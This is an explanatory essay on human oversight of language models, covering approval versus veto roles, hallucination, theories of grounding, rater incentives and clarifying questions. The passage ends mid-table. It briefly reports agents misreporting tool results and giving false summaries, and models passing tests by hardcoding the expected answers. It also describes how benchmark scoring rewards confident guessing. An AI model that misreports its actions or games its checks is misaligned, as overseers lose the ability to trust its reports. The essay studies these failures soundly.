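# Human oversight of language models: what it contributes to grounding and to preventing errors

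## What does it mean to put a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who must give input or approval before an automated system can act or its output can take effect. The phrase is decades old, but most people now hear it in connection with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to have a person check their work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that policymakers, developers and the companies that deploy AI have come to agree that human oversight is a priority, and that chatbot makers tell users to double-check the answers. The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

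People might catch a language model's mistakes, and they may also help connect its words to the world and to what its user means, which researchers call grounding. How much a person can do of either depends on the stage at which they take part and what they can see at that stage.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token may be a whole word or part of one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fit that text well. Developers then train the model further, relying heavily on people's ratings of outputs, so that it follows instructions and answers questions.

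Nothing in this procedure looks up a fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different, confident and wrong expansions, one of them "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". They attribute such errors to the difference between patterns and one-off facts. Spelling and grammar recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday may appear once or never and can't be worked out from the name, so the model guesses the date and states it in flawless prose.

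They also prove a version of this. Take a collection of texts, half of them valid and half randomly chosen errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort it, counting every text above a certain threshold as valid. Then, for any model and any error-free training text:

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of erroneous texts) − (calibration gap)

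The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their actual share. Pretraining tends to keep it small. The middle term of the bound is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate false ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few such errors with country capitals, which appear often in the training text.

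Researchers call fabricated or inaccurate content that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Later training reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models causes it to persist. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains when uncertain. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer more often and made far fewer errors.

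A plain chatbot stops once it has produced its answer, but an agent continues to act. Developers connect the model to tools, such as a file system, an email account or a hospital's ordering software, and run it in a cycle. The model generates a command, the software executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model then generates the next command, with little direction from a person in between. The model is still predicting words, as it does in a chatbot, but some of those words now cause actions.

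### Four points at which people enter

WashU (Washington University in St. Louis), whose medical school shares a record system with the hospital group BJC HealthCare, describes a typical use. Patients across the system send more than 5 million messages a year through an online portal. A tool inside the record system drafts a reply to each message using relevant parts of the patient's record. A clinician must edit, approve or discard the draft before anything reaches the patient. In a clinic like this, people can affect the model's work at four points.

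Human raters judge a language model's outputs during training, before a clinic buys the model. A rater who works for the developer might see two replies to a message about chest pain and pick the better one. The developer then trains the model to produce replies that people prefer, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters' choices influence the replies that the clinic's patients get, even though the raters never meet those patients.

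People also answer and correct the model in conversation. For example, a nurse might type that the patient means her blood-pressure tablets, not the antibiotic, and the model then produces a new draft. The model may also generate a question about which tablets the patient means, which the nurse can answer.

During review, a clinician reads the finished draft and decides what to do with it. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* covers one live deployment of GPT-4 drafts in which physicians kept the pleasantries and made substantive edits to the rest.

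Finally, people supervise actions. Epic, the company that makes the record system, now offers a tool that listens to a patient's visit, drafts the note and queues orders. If each order waits until a clinician signs it, the clinician's job is still close to reviewing a draft. If the clinic lets the software place orders by itself, the clinician has to keep control of a series of actions, some of them irreversible.

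One person often acts at several of these points at once. Mitchell and colleagues stress that the user of an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe and approving it. Users who face many approval requests in a row stop paying close attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person *on* the loop, by contrast, watches a system that runs by itself, and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the two roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing, not in how close the person is to the system. A process with a person in the loop yields no output without their contribution, whereas a process with a person on the loop yields its output by default, though the person can prevent, change or override it.

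A clinician is in the loop if a draft cannot leave the clinic until they approve it, and on the loop if a confirmation goes out after ten minutes unless somebody stops it. The two arrangements can look almost identical on a screen, but if the clinician is at lunch, nothing goes out under the approval rule and everything does under the veto rule. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation nonetheless places them at neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, as though the veto window gave the machine only slightly more authority.

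A person on the loop can also intervene at different times. Someone watching live can stop the current reply, while someone who audits the logs weekly can only improve later ones. Or the clinic can set limits before the software runs, for instance that it may confirm appointments but never mention a dose, and revise them with experience. Baum and Laux think that limits set in advance may remain workable for agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

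Baum and Laux also draw a stronger conclusion, that oversight in the legal sense belongs on the loop. They define an overseer as someone whom an organisation has prepared and positioned to monitor a system and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. A clinician who must click "approve" on every draft and does so without reading it is in the loop but is clearly not overseeing the system. The distinction is less clear for a clinician who reads every draft, because that person is both a required step in the process and a check on it. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they treat the combination as a design problem because whoever has to keep the process moving may lack the critical distance to stop it.

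Some of the confusion arises because the phrase draws on three traditions. Mitchell and colleagues trace one of them to aviation, where the human operator of an automated system is there to prevent unintended harm. In the control of autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and participants in that debate classify weapons by whether a human must start an attack, may abort one or has no part in it. In machine learning, the human is an annotator who labels data, often the examples about which the system is least certain, so that the next version of the model does better. A user who approves an agent's action can fill all three roles at once, because they are supposed to prevent harm, they authorise the action, and their approval may become training data. A company that advertises a human in the loop could mean any of these roles, including the annotator, who has no power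 to stop a bad reply from reaching a user.

### Three senses of grounding

Grounding is also ambiguous. *Referential grounding* is the connection between a model's words and the things in the world they refer to. When a patient writes that her ankle is swollen, a clinician can press the ankle and has felt swelling before. A text-only model has learned which other words tend to appear with "swollen". Whether that connects its words to actual ankles has long been disputed.

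*Communicative grounding* is the work two parties do to establish that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. For example, when a patient asks whether he can return to his usual dose, a nurse might ask whether he means the dose from before the operation. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often clinicians and language models ask patients questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while drafts from three small language models did so in 2% without any adaptation to the task. Of these drafts, 89% contained a medical assessment, compared with 34% of the clinicians' replies. A prompt that briefly explained the themes found in good replies raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 26%, so part of the gap came from the information the models were given. Larger models may have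 different baseline rates.

*Source grounding* means that identified documents or data support an answer's claims. If the draft gives Monday's potassium level and links to the laboratory report, anyone with access to the record can check the number in seconds.

A reply can have one of these properties and lack another. If the laboratory report comes from a mislabelled sample, the draft can match the report and still be wrong about the patient. Or the draft may give the correct potassium level when the patient asked about something else.

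### What can go wrong, and what a reader could see

A human check is supposed to catch at least five types of error, which differ in what the reader needs besides the output to spot them.

| Failure | In the clinic | What a reader needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The draft mentions a blood test that nobody ordered | The patient's record |
| Ignored instruction | The clinic ruled out dosage advice and the draft gives a dose | The instruction |
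| Missing context | The draft suggests ibuprofen to a patient who told a nurse by phone about a stomach bleed | Knowledge that may not be in the record |
| Omission | The draft answers a question about a cough and leaves out when to seek urgent help | An independent idea of a complete reply |
| Wrong action | The software books a scan for the wrong patient and reports success | A log of what the software did |

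A reader who has only the output can detect few problems beyond clumsy wording, a contradiction between two sentences, or a claim that common knowledge rules out. Of the other failures, ignored instructions are the easiest to notice, because the reader is often the person who gave them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though anyone who has the question can count one. They also asked a model for the first author's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model ignored the instruction by answering, but a reader who does not know the birthday cannot tell that the model did not know it either.

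Omissions are also hard for a reviewer to catch, because there is no wrong sentence to notice. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automated error checker over 1,570 drafts at Stanford and compared those that clinicians used with those they discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, against 0.69 for the discarded ones. Blatant defects, such as the wrong name in the greeting, were rarer in the used drafts, but missed escalations of care and missing advice on when to seek help were slightly more common.

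This pattern is consistent with clinicians filtering out what they can see, but the evidence is thin. Clinicians used only 132 of the drafts, the increases were around one percentage point or less, and in a validation sample the checker's detailed labels matched a physician's on just half of the messages. In the same sample, the physician flagged many breaches of clinic workflow that the checker missed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the checker lacked the necessary context because staff sometimes never write workflow rules down.

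Even a careful reading of an agent's text may not reveal that the agent took a wrong action. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that call a real tool with the wrong settings or misreport what the tool returned. In these cases, the agent's closing summary might also be false.

### What any check depends on

A human check removes an error only if the reviewer looks at the output, notices the error and corrects it. The reviewer also has to leave correct outputs alone, or the check will add new errors.

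*Coverage* is the share of a model's outputs that a person reviews. The *catch rate* is the share of all its wrong outputs that reviewers both detect and correct. A *false override* occurs when a reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Suppose the model drafts 1,000 replies and 100 are wrong. Clinicians read 800 of the drafts, including 80 of the wrong ones, notice 50 errors and fix 40 properly. Coverage is 80% and the catch rate is 40%. If the clinicians also spoil 10 good drafts, 70 wrong replies go out (100 − 40 + 10). If false overrides outnumbered catches, the clinic would send fewer wrong replies without review.

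Having an approval button shows little about whether human oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point, and calls for evaluations of oversight to measure detection, the quality of interventions, the time and mental effort they take, and how well things recover afterwards.

Noticing is the step most exposed to *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough. Mitchell and colleagues report that people agree with an AI system's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own. A clinician who reads the patient's message and decides what to say before opening the draft has something to compare it with, while the draft may shape how a clinician who opens it first sees the case. Users also mistake a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy, but pretraining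 makes models fluent whether or not their facts are right.

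## Can human feedback tie a model's words to the world?

Long before modern chatbots, cognitive scientists asked how a machine's symbols could mean anything. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) considered programs that rearrange symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shapes. People can read meanings into such a program's output, as they do with a book, but those meanings come from their own heads. Harnad asked how the meanings could belong to the system itself, and called this the symbol grounding problem.

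Harnad compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown string of characters with others, so the learner never finds out what any of them is about. A codebreaker might still make progress, having already learned a language and knowing the kind of world the text describes. A learner with no first language would have no known meanings to start from, and Harnad thought the program was in that position.

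Harnad's own solution was to ground words through the senses. To use the word "horse", a system would need internal copies of how horses look, so that it could tell two of them apart, and learned detectors for the features that separate horses from donkeys and everything else. Once enough words are grounded this way, descriptions can supply the rest. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a sentence. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls the sensory kind of grounding direct and the verbal kind indirect. If he is right that direct grounding has to come first, people's ratings of text can't ground a model that has no senses.

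### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke, written as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*). The intent in "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. Training text contains many *e*'s but no *i*'s, so they argue that a model trained only on text has too little to learn the relation from, however much text it gets.

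In Bender and Koller's illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't observe the islands, but it becomes excellent at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write that in similar exchanges and A will assume that the reply means something. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't connect the words "bear" or "stick" to anything, so it can't help. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

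Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus thought experiment is a poor guide to what language models can do. The claim about meaning could still be right, but it applies only to systems trained purely to predict strings. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, or from data in which people have labelled how one passage relates to another. A chatbot trained with RLHF has also been trained on people's choices between replies.

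### The vector grounding argument

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that those choices can be enough. The title refers to vectors, the long lists of numbers that language models use instead of symbols in Harnad's sense. A model converts tokens into vectors and transforms them by learned arithmetic. The paper asks whether any of the resulting internal states are about things like dogs or uranium, regardless of how a human reader interprets the output.

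1. Referential grounding is the kind that matters. Linking a word to an image, to other words or to a database only links one representation to another, and leaves open how any of them reaches the world.
2. For an internal state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing through some causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire.
3. It must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets from a history of selection.
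4. A language model's states carry information about the world indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote the training text.
5. Training on human preferences selects some of those states because they help the model get the world right.
6. Some of the model's states therefore represent the world, and the outputs that they help to cause are meaningful too.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts the first premise but maintains that the problem is unsolved. The fourth premise is fairly easy to accept. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still think and talk about it because others have told them about it.

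The demand for selection comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning through biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping it, which is why hearts still exist. A heart has this function even when it fails to pump. Similarly, evolution kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so detecting edges is their function. When an optical illusion triggers them where there is no edge, their response is an error. Smoke carries information about fire but has no function, so it can't be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière want a theory on which a model's states can be wrong, because a state must be able to misrepresent things in order to represent them.

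In pretraining, a prediction succeeds if it matches the next token in the text, even if the text is false, so the standard of success lies within language. Coelho Mollo and Millière think preference training adds a standard outside language. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of replies and always choose the more truthful one, and training makes the chosen replies more probable. The internal patterns that survive are those that helped produce true replies by carrying information about the facts.

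On this account, two identical networks can differ in meaning because they have different histories. If someone filled an untrained network with random numbers that happened to match a trained chatbot's exactly, it would generate the same replies, but its states would have no function and so, at first, no reference. Many readers will find that hard to believe. The philosopher Grindrod objects instead that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability, so it would be odd if a fairly marginal procedure determined whether the model has meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and meaning are separate, since quite simple animals have states that are about things. They also suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone is sometimes enough for meaning. Networks trained only to predict moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board, and these states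 affect which moves the networks predict.

The theory's standard for meaning may be too low. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the pair's summary of their paper, points out that engineers also tune a PID controller, the simple device that holds an oven at a set temperature, so that its states guide successful behaviour. A defender can accept that the controller represents temperature in a minimal way, which keeps the theory consistent but also shows how little it requires.

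### Why a camera or a robot body might not help

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to refer. A text-only model can meet both conditions for reference, information and selection, and contact with the world matters only if it shaped the model's internal states during training.

CLIP learns to connect word vectors to picture vectors, but it is trained only to match images with their captions. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps and a separate controller moves a robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. Newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, train on images, language and movements together. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some of these systems' internal states persist through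 training because they help the robot bring about the right result, which is the kind of history their theory requires.

Their doubts about CLIP seem inconsistent with their being readier to accept that RLHF can ground a model's states. A caption usually fits a photograph because of what was in front of the camera, just as a reply may please a rater because it is true. If the connection between truth and a rater's approval can ground a state, it is unclear why the connection between a scene and its caption can't.

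Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree more fundamentally with Harnad, who holds that grounding begins with a sensory detector. They regard the detector's output as another representation and think we still have to explain what makes it about horses.

### Words that already refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think that a model's words may refer without any feedback. If ants left trails in the sand that happened to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the trails would not be about anyone. But suppose a logic student, Luke, has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with that proof, and texts it to a friend. Luke's message is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. It is still about Peano, even though Luke has never met him and the one substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel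 instead.

Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to the man himself. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that something outside the speaker's head fixes what a word refers to. It also explains how people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech, since their word "beech" refers to whatever the experts use it for.

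A language model trains on words that have such histories. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether its own words inherit their reference depends on whether the model counts as part of the community, a question they leave open. They compare the model to an imaginary man called Izzy, who has lived his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If Izzy learned to send messages like "Get me out of here!", most people would take him to be talking about the world.

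*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do. Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, also required this intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, because small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. Whether a language model has even this modest intention is an open question.

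The two accounts address partly different questions. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words refer, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask first about the internal states that produce the words. A chatbot's "Peano" could refer to Peano thanks to the community, even if nothing inside the model represents him. So human feedback might still affect what the model's internal states are about, even if the words can refer without it.

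### What do raters select for?

Suppose a user asks when Gödel published his incompleteness theorems. One reply, "I think it was 1931", is right. Another, "Gödel published them in 1929", is wrong but sounds more confident. A rater who looks up the date will choose the first, so the reward depends on when Gödel published. But a rater who goes by tone will choose the second, whatever the true date is.

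Real pools of raters are mixed. Imagine many such pairs, each with one right and one wrong date and with one confident and one hesitant reply, where the confident reply is the right one half the time. One rater in five looks up the date and the others go by tone. Everyone chooses the right date when it comes in the confident reply, and only the checkers choose it otherwise:

share of choices that favour the right date = ½ × 100% + ½ × 20% = 60%

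share of choices that favour the confident reply = ½ × 100% + ½ × 80% = 90%

Training on these choices would push the model a little towards accuracy and a lot towards sounding sure.

The fact that raters judge text and often don't check the world is therefore a serious objection to the vector grounding argument, but not a fatal one. The argument requires only that truth have some effect on which states survive, and 60% is better than chance. Raters who look nothing up still know things, and would reject a reply that puts Paris in Germany. But if no rater knows or checks the date, raters will choose the right one half the time, and their choices will give the model's states no new connection to what happened in 1931.

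The rater's choice also reaches the language model indirectly. In standard RLHF, developers use the choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people would prefer, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Some developers avoid this intermediate step with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. A reward model does not look anything up either. The best argument that feedback still ties words to the world is that indirect connections count, as they do for people who know about uranium only from others. This argument works for facts that the reward model has learned. For an obscure date that it has not learned, the score has to depend on something else, such as how earlier winning replies sounded, so careful raters' work may end up teaching style.

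A deeper worry is that raters reward what pleases them, including agreement with their own views, so training may select internal states that track what people like rather than what is true. Those states would still be about something in the world, namely the raters. A defender can answer that evolution doesn't select for truth as such either. An animal that flees from harmless shadows may outlive a more accurate one, because missing one predator does more harm than many false alarms. Its alarm is still about predators, since predators explain why evolution kept it. By the same reasoning, an internal state that training kept because raters approved of the model's answers can be about dates if they approved because the dates were right. This has to be checked for each internal state, and the answer may well differ between capital cities and drug doses. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves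 suspect that some of what models represent may not match human concepts at all.

### Training without a rater

Developers also train models against automatic checks. The model writes a program, software runs it on a set of tests, and the model earns a reward if the program passes, without a person judging the attempt. The reward depends on what the program does, however convincing the code looks, so training favours states that carry information about how programs behave. On the selection theory, this should ground those states at least as well as a rater's approval does.

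Bender and Koller argue that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, would not learn how to execute a program, because it would never see one run. But even they concede that such code includes unit tests, which specify the output that a given input should produce. A learner equipped to recognise and interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Running the tests on the model's own programs gives it more grounding, because the results show whether its own attempts succeed.

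The tests would ground only the words for things they check. They might connect "sorted" to sorted lists, but they wouldn't connect "swollen" to anything. A model can also pass the tests by writing a program that returns the expected answers for them and fails on everything else. Its states would then track the tests rather than what the tests were meant to check.

People usually write the automatic tests, so they decide what counts as success even when they don't judge each attempt. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory doesn't require people to set the standard. Evolution, for example, produced edge-detecting neurons with nobody rating the results. If the theory is right, human feedback is one of several ways to ground a model. Its advantage is that raters can judge replies about grief or a swollen ankle, for which nobody has a reliable automatic test.

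### Why reference doesn't make answers accurate

The vector grounding argument gives a plausible account of how some states of some models could be about the world, if selection gives states their content. It doesn't show that the models understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this explicitly, with the example of an edge-detecting neuron that represents edges without knowing what an edge is.

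Even if feedback ties a model's words to the world, what the model says can still be false. Luke's message is false because it refers to Peano, whereas the ants' trails refer to nothing and so can't be false. When Adam Kalai and his colleagues tested a model, it gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai. It was wrong about him only if his name referred to him, and it lacked the date. Feedback can also be strong enough to ground a state but too weak to make it reliable. In the Gödel example, one careful rater in five might be enough for the model's states to be about the year of publication, but whenever the more confident reply gave the wrong date, 80% of the choices would still reward it.

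## Do questions and corrections help a model understand its user?

A model can refer to the right things and still answer the wrong question. For example, a draft for the patient who asks about his usual dose may describe the right drug but assume the wrong dose. The model could fix this by asking a question, or the user could correct it.

### How people check that they have understood each other

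*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) begins with a recorded conversation. Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". Clark and Brennan point out that Alan managed to ask his question only when Barbara had understood him.

Clark and Brennan divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The two continue until both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. A conversation about changing a dose requires more certainty than a casual chat.

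People look for positive evidence that they have been understood. A listener may say "uh huh", keep paying attention, or give a relevant reply. An irrelevant reply exposes a misunderstanding, as when Groucho Marx says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones and Chico asks where he should meet him. A relevant reply is good evidence that a person has understood, but weaker evidence that a language model has, because the model can reply fluently and relevantly about "the usual dose" by guessing which dose the patient meant.

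Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimise the work that speaker and listener do together. Saying something rough and letting the other person ask is often easier than planning a perfect sentence. Someone who types a short, vague request into a chatbot is doing what works with people, but it works only if the listener asks when the request is unclear.

### How often do models ask?

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counted three of the acts people use to establish understanding. A clarifying question checks what the speaker meant. A follow-up question asks for more about something the listener has already understood, such as how a person feels about the new job she just mentioned. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding.

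One study compared messages from people and GPT-3.5 in 300 conversations, 100 each from collections covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 generated its own next message from the conversation so far. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts, such as follow-up and clarifying questions, in both sets of messages. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain these acts. In the emotional-support conversations, supporters asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and clarifying questions in 3%, compared with 11% and none for GPT-3.5.

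Getting a model to ask more questions is easier than getting it to ask them when a person would. When a prompt told GPT-3.5 to ask more, its follow-up questions rose to 42% of messages, well above the human rate. The timing of these questions matched that of human supporters somewhat better than before, but the timing of the few clarifying questions it added matched no better than chance.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that in real chatbot logs, users clarified in 6% of turns and models in 2%. People playing the assistant in a separate set of conversations also clarified in only 2% of turns, so comparing the models with their users makes the models look worse than they were. The gap in follow-up questions is more convincing. Chatbot users asked about 16 times as many as the models, whereas users talking to a human assistant asked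 only 1.7 times as many as the assistant. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The tasks differed between the collections, which may explain part of these gaps.

Misunderstandings tended to cluster. In one set of logs, the chance that a user would correct or rephrase an earlier request in a given turn was 12% at the start, and 30% if they had also done so in their previous turn. An early failure might cause later ones, but a difficult request would produce the same pattern.

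Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues also built a test from 1,740 real opening requests. They used a trained predictor of the user's next action to label which requests called for a question. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% when one was. Some of the test's labels are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, though many people would be happy with a list of causes.

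Newer models vary greatly in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave agents office tasks with missing information and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. By then, much of the work might rest on a guess.

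How often an agent asks for clarification can also depend on its harness, the program that assembles its context and runs its tools. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four harnesses. When the instructions were unclear or incomplete, agents in one harness asked for clarification in 27% of runs, compared with about 9% to 11% in the other three. A company that wants an agent to ask more questions may therefore find it more effective to change the harness than the model.

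### Why training can discourage questions

Preference training usually rewards a model for its next reply, so a question can look worse than an answer even if it would lead to a better answer later. Shaikh and colleagues (2023) examined UltraFeedback, a synthetic collection of preference judgements, and found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones.

They then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. Training on example conversations had no measurable effect on how well its questions and acknowledgements matched the places where people used them. Training on UltraFeedback's preferences made the match steadily worse. After preference training, the model acknowledged more often, but in the wrong places. Other small models trained on human preferences used questions and acknowledgements less often and matched people's timing less well.

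Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward so that a reply earns credit for what happens later in the conversation:

value of a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement score)

A second language model plays the user and has a goal that the model in training can't see. Suppose the model in training can either guess a patient's usual dose or ask for it. Guessing leads to a correct final answer half the time. Asking raises that to 90% but adds a length penalty of 0.1. If the engagement scores are equal, asking is worth 0.8 and guessing 0.5. A rater who saw only the next message would be comparing a complete answer with a question that doesn't yet provide one.

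Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Task performance rose by an average of 18.5%, in relative terms, across writing, coding and mathematics. The trained model still failed most of the harder tasks. Its accuracy on difficult maths problems, for example, rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

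### When a request arrives in pieces

Asking helps only if the model uses the answer well. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for the snowball fight, then supplies at most one detail per turn. A model that answers before the user mentions melting will give three hours, and it has to abandon that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

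Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Scores fell by 39% on average when the instruction was split across several messages. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. Most of the loss came from lower reliability. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

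The conversations suggest this happened because models offered complete answers too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and kept building on those answers even after new details contradicted them. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected the ones in between.

Restating everything at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when it received the full instruction at once, 59 when it received the instruction in pieces, and 77 when the user finished by repeating all the pieces together. It scored 91 when it received the same list of pieces at the start of a new conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the 14-point difference probably comes from the earlier conversation. When a chatbot goes wrong, users may do better to start a new conversation with a complete request than to keep correcting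 it.

Newer models still have this problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o lost 19 points when instructions arrived in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 16 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14. The trend is encouraging, but the newest model's loss was only about a quarter smaller than GPT-4o's. Neither this test nor AM-Bench included OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which may do better.

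Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They replaced each one with the single word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks graded pass or fail, this turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures. The average score across all tasks rose by less than three points, because the change helped greatly when the model had to issue software commands but hurt when it had to write code. Earlier replies can contain useful work as well as bad guesses, so deleting all of them is a poor general remedy.

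Access to documents doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that every retrieval method it tested gave worse answers when a question arrived over several turns, partly because splitting and rewording the question changed which documents the search returned. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' real questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the opening question to 59 on the first follow-up. The follow-ups might be harder to answer, though, so the drop may not be due to the conversation itself.

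There is some evidence that the best models can at least find what the user told them earlier. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how models use evidence from a conversation's history. GPT-5 was right on 76 of 100 questions in all three conversation states, while several open models varied far more. However, many corrections require a model to discard a wrong answer it built without an earlier fact, which is harder than retrieving that fact.

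### What questions do to the person who answers them

Even a well-chosen question can have a drawback, because it affects how carefully the user checks what comes next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation directly.

Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three parts, and each part paired a stated requirement with a preference the participant hadn't yet expressed. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the participant wanted to install it personally or have someone else do it. The researchers assembled the three recommendations from prewritten paragraphs. One met every requirement, and the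 other two each broke exactly one.

The recommendations always matched the preferences participants gave in their answers. A faulty one might be for a lock that the participant could install themselves, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the fault by comparing the recommendation with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

| | No questions | Two questions |
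|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
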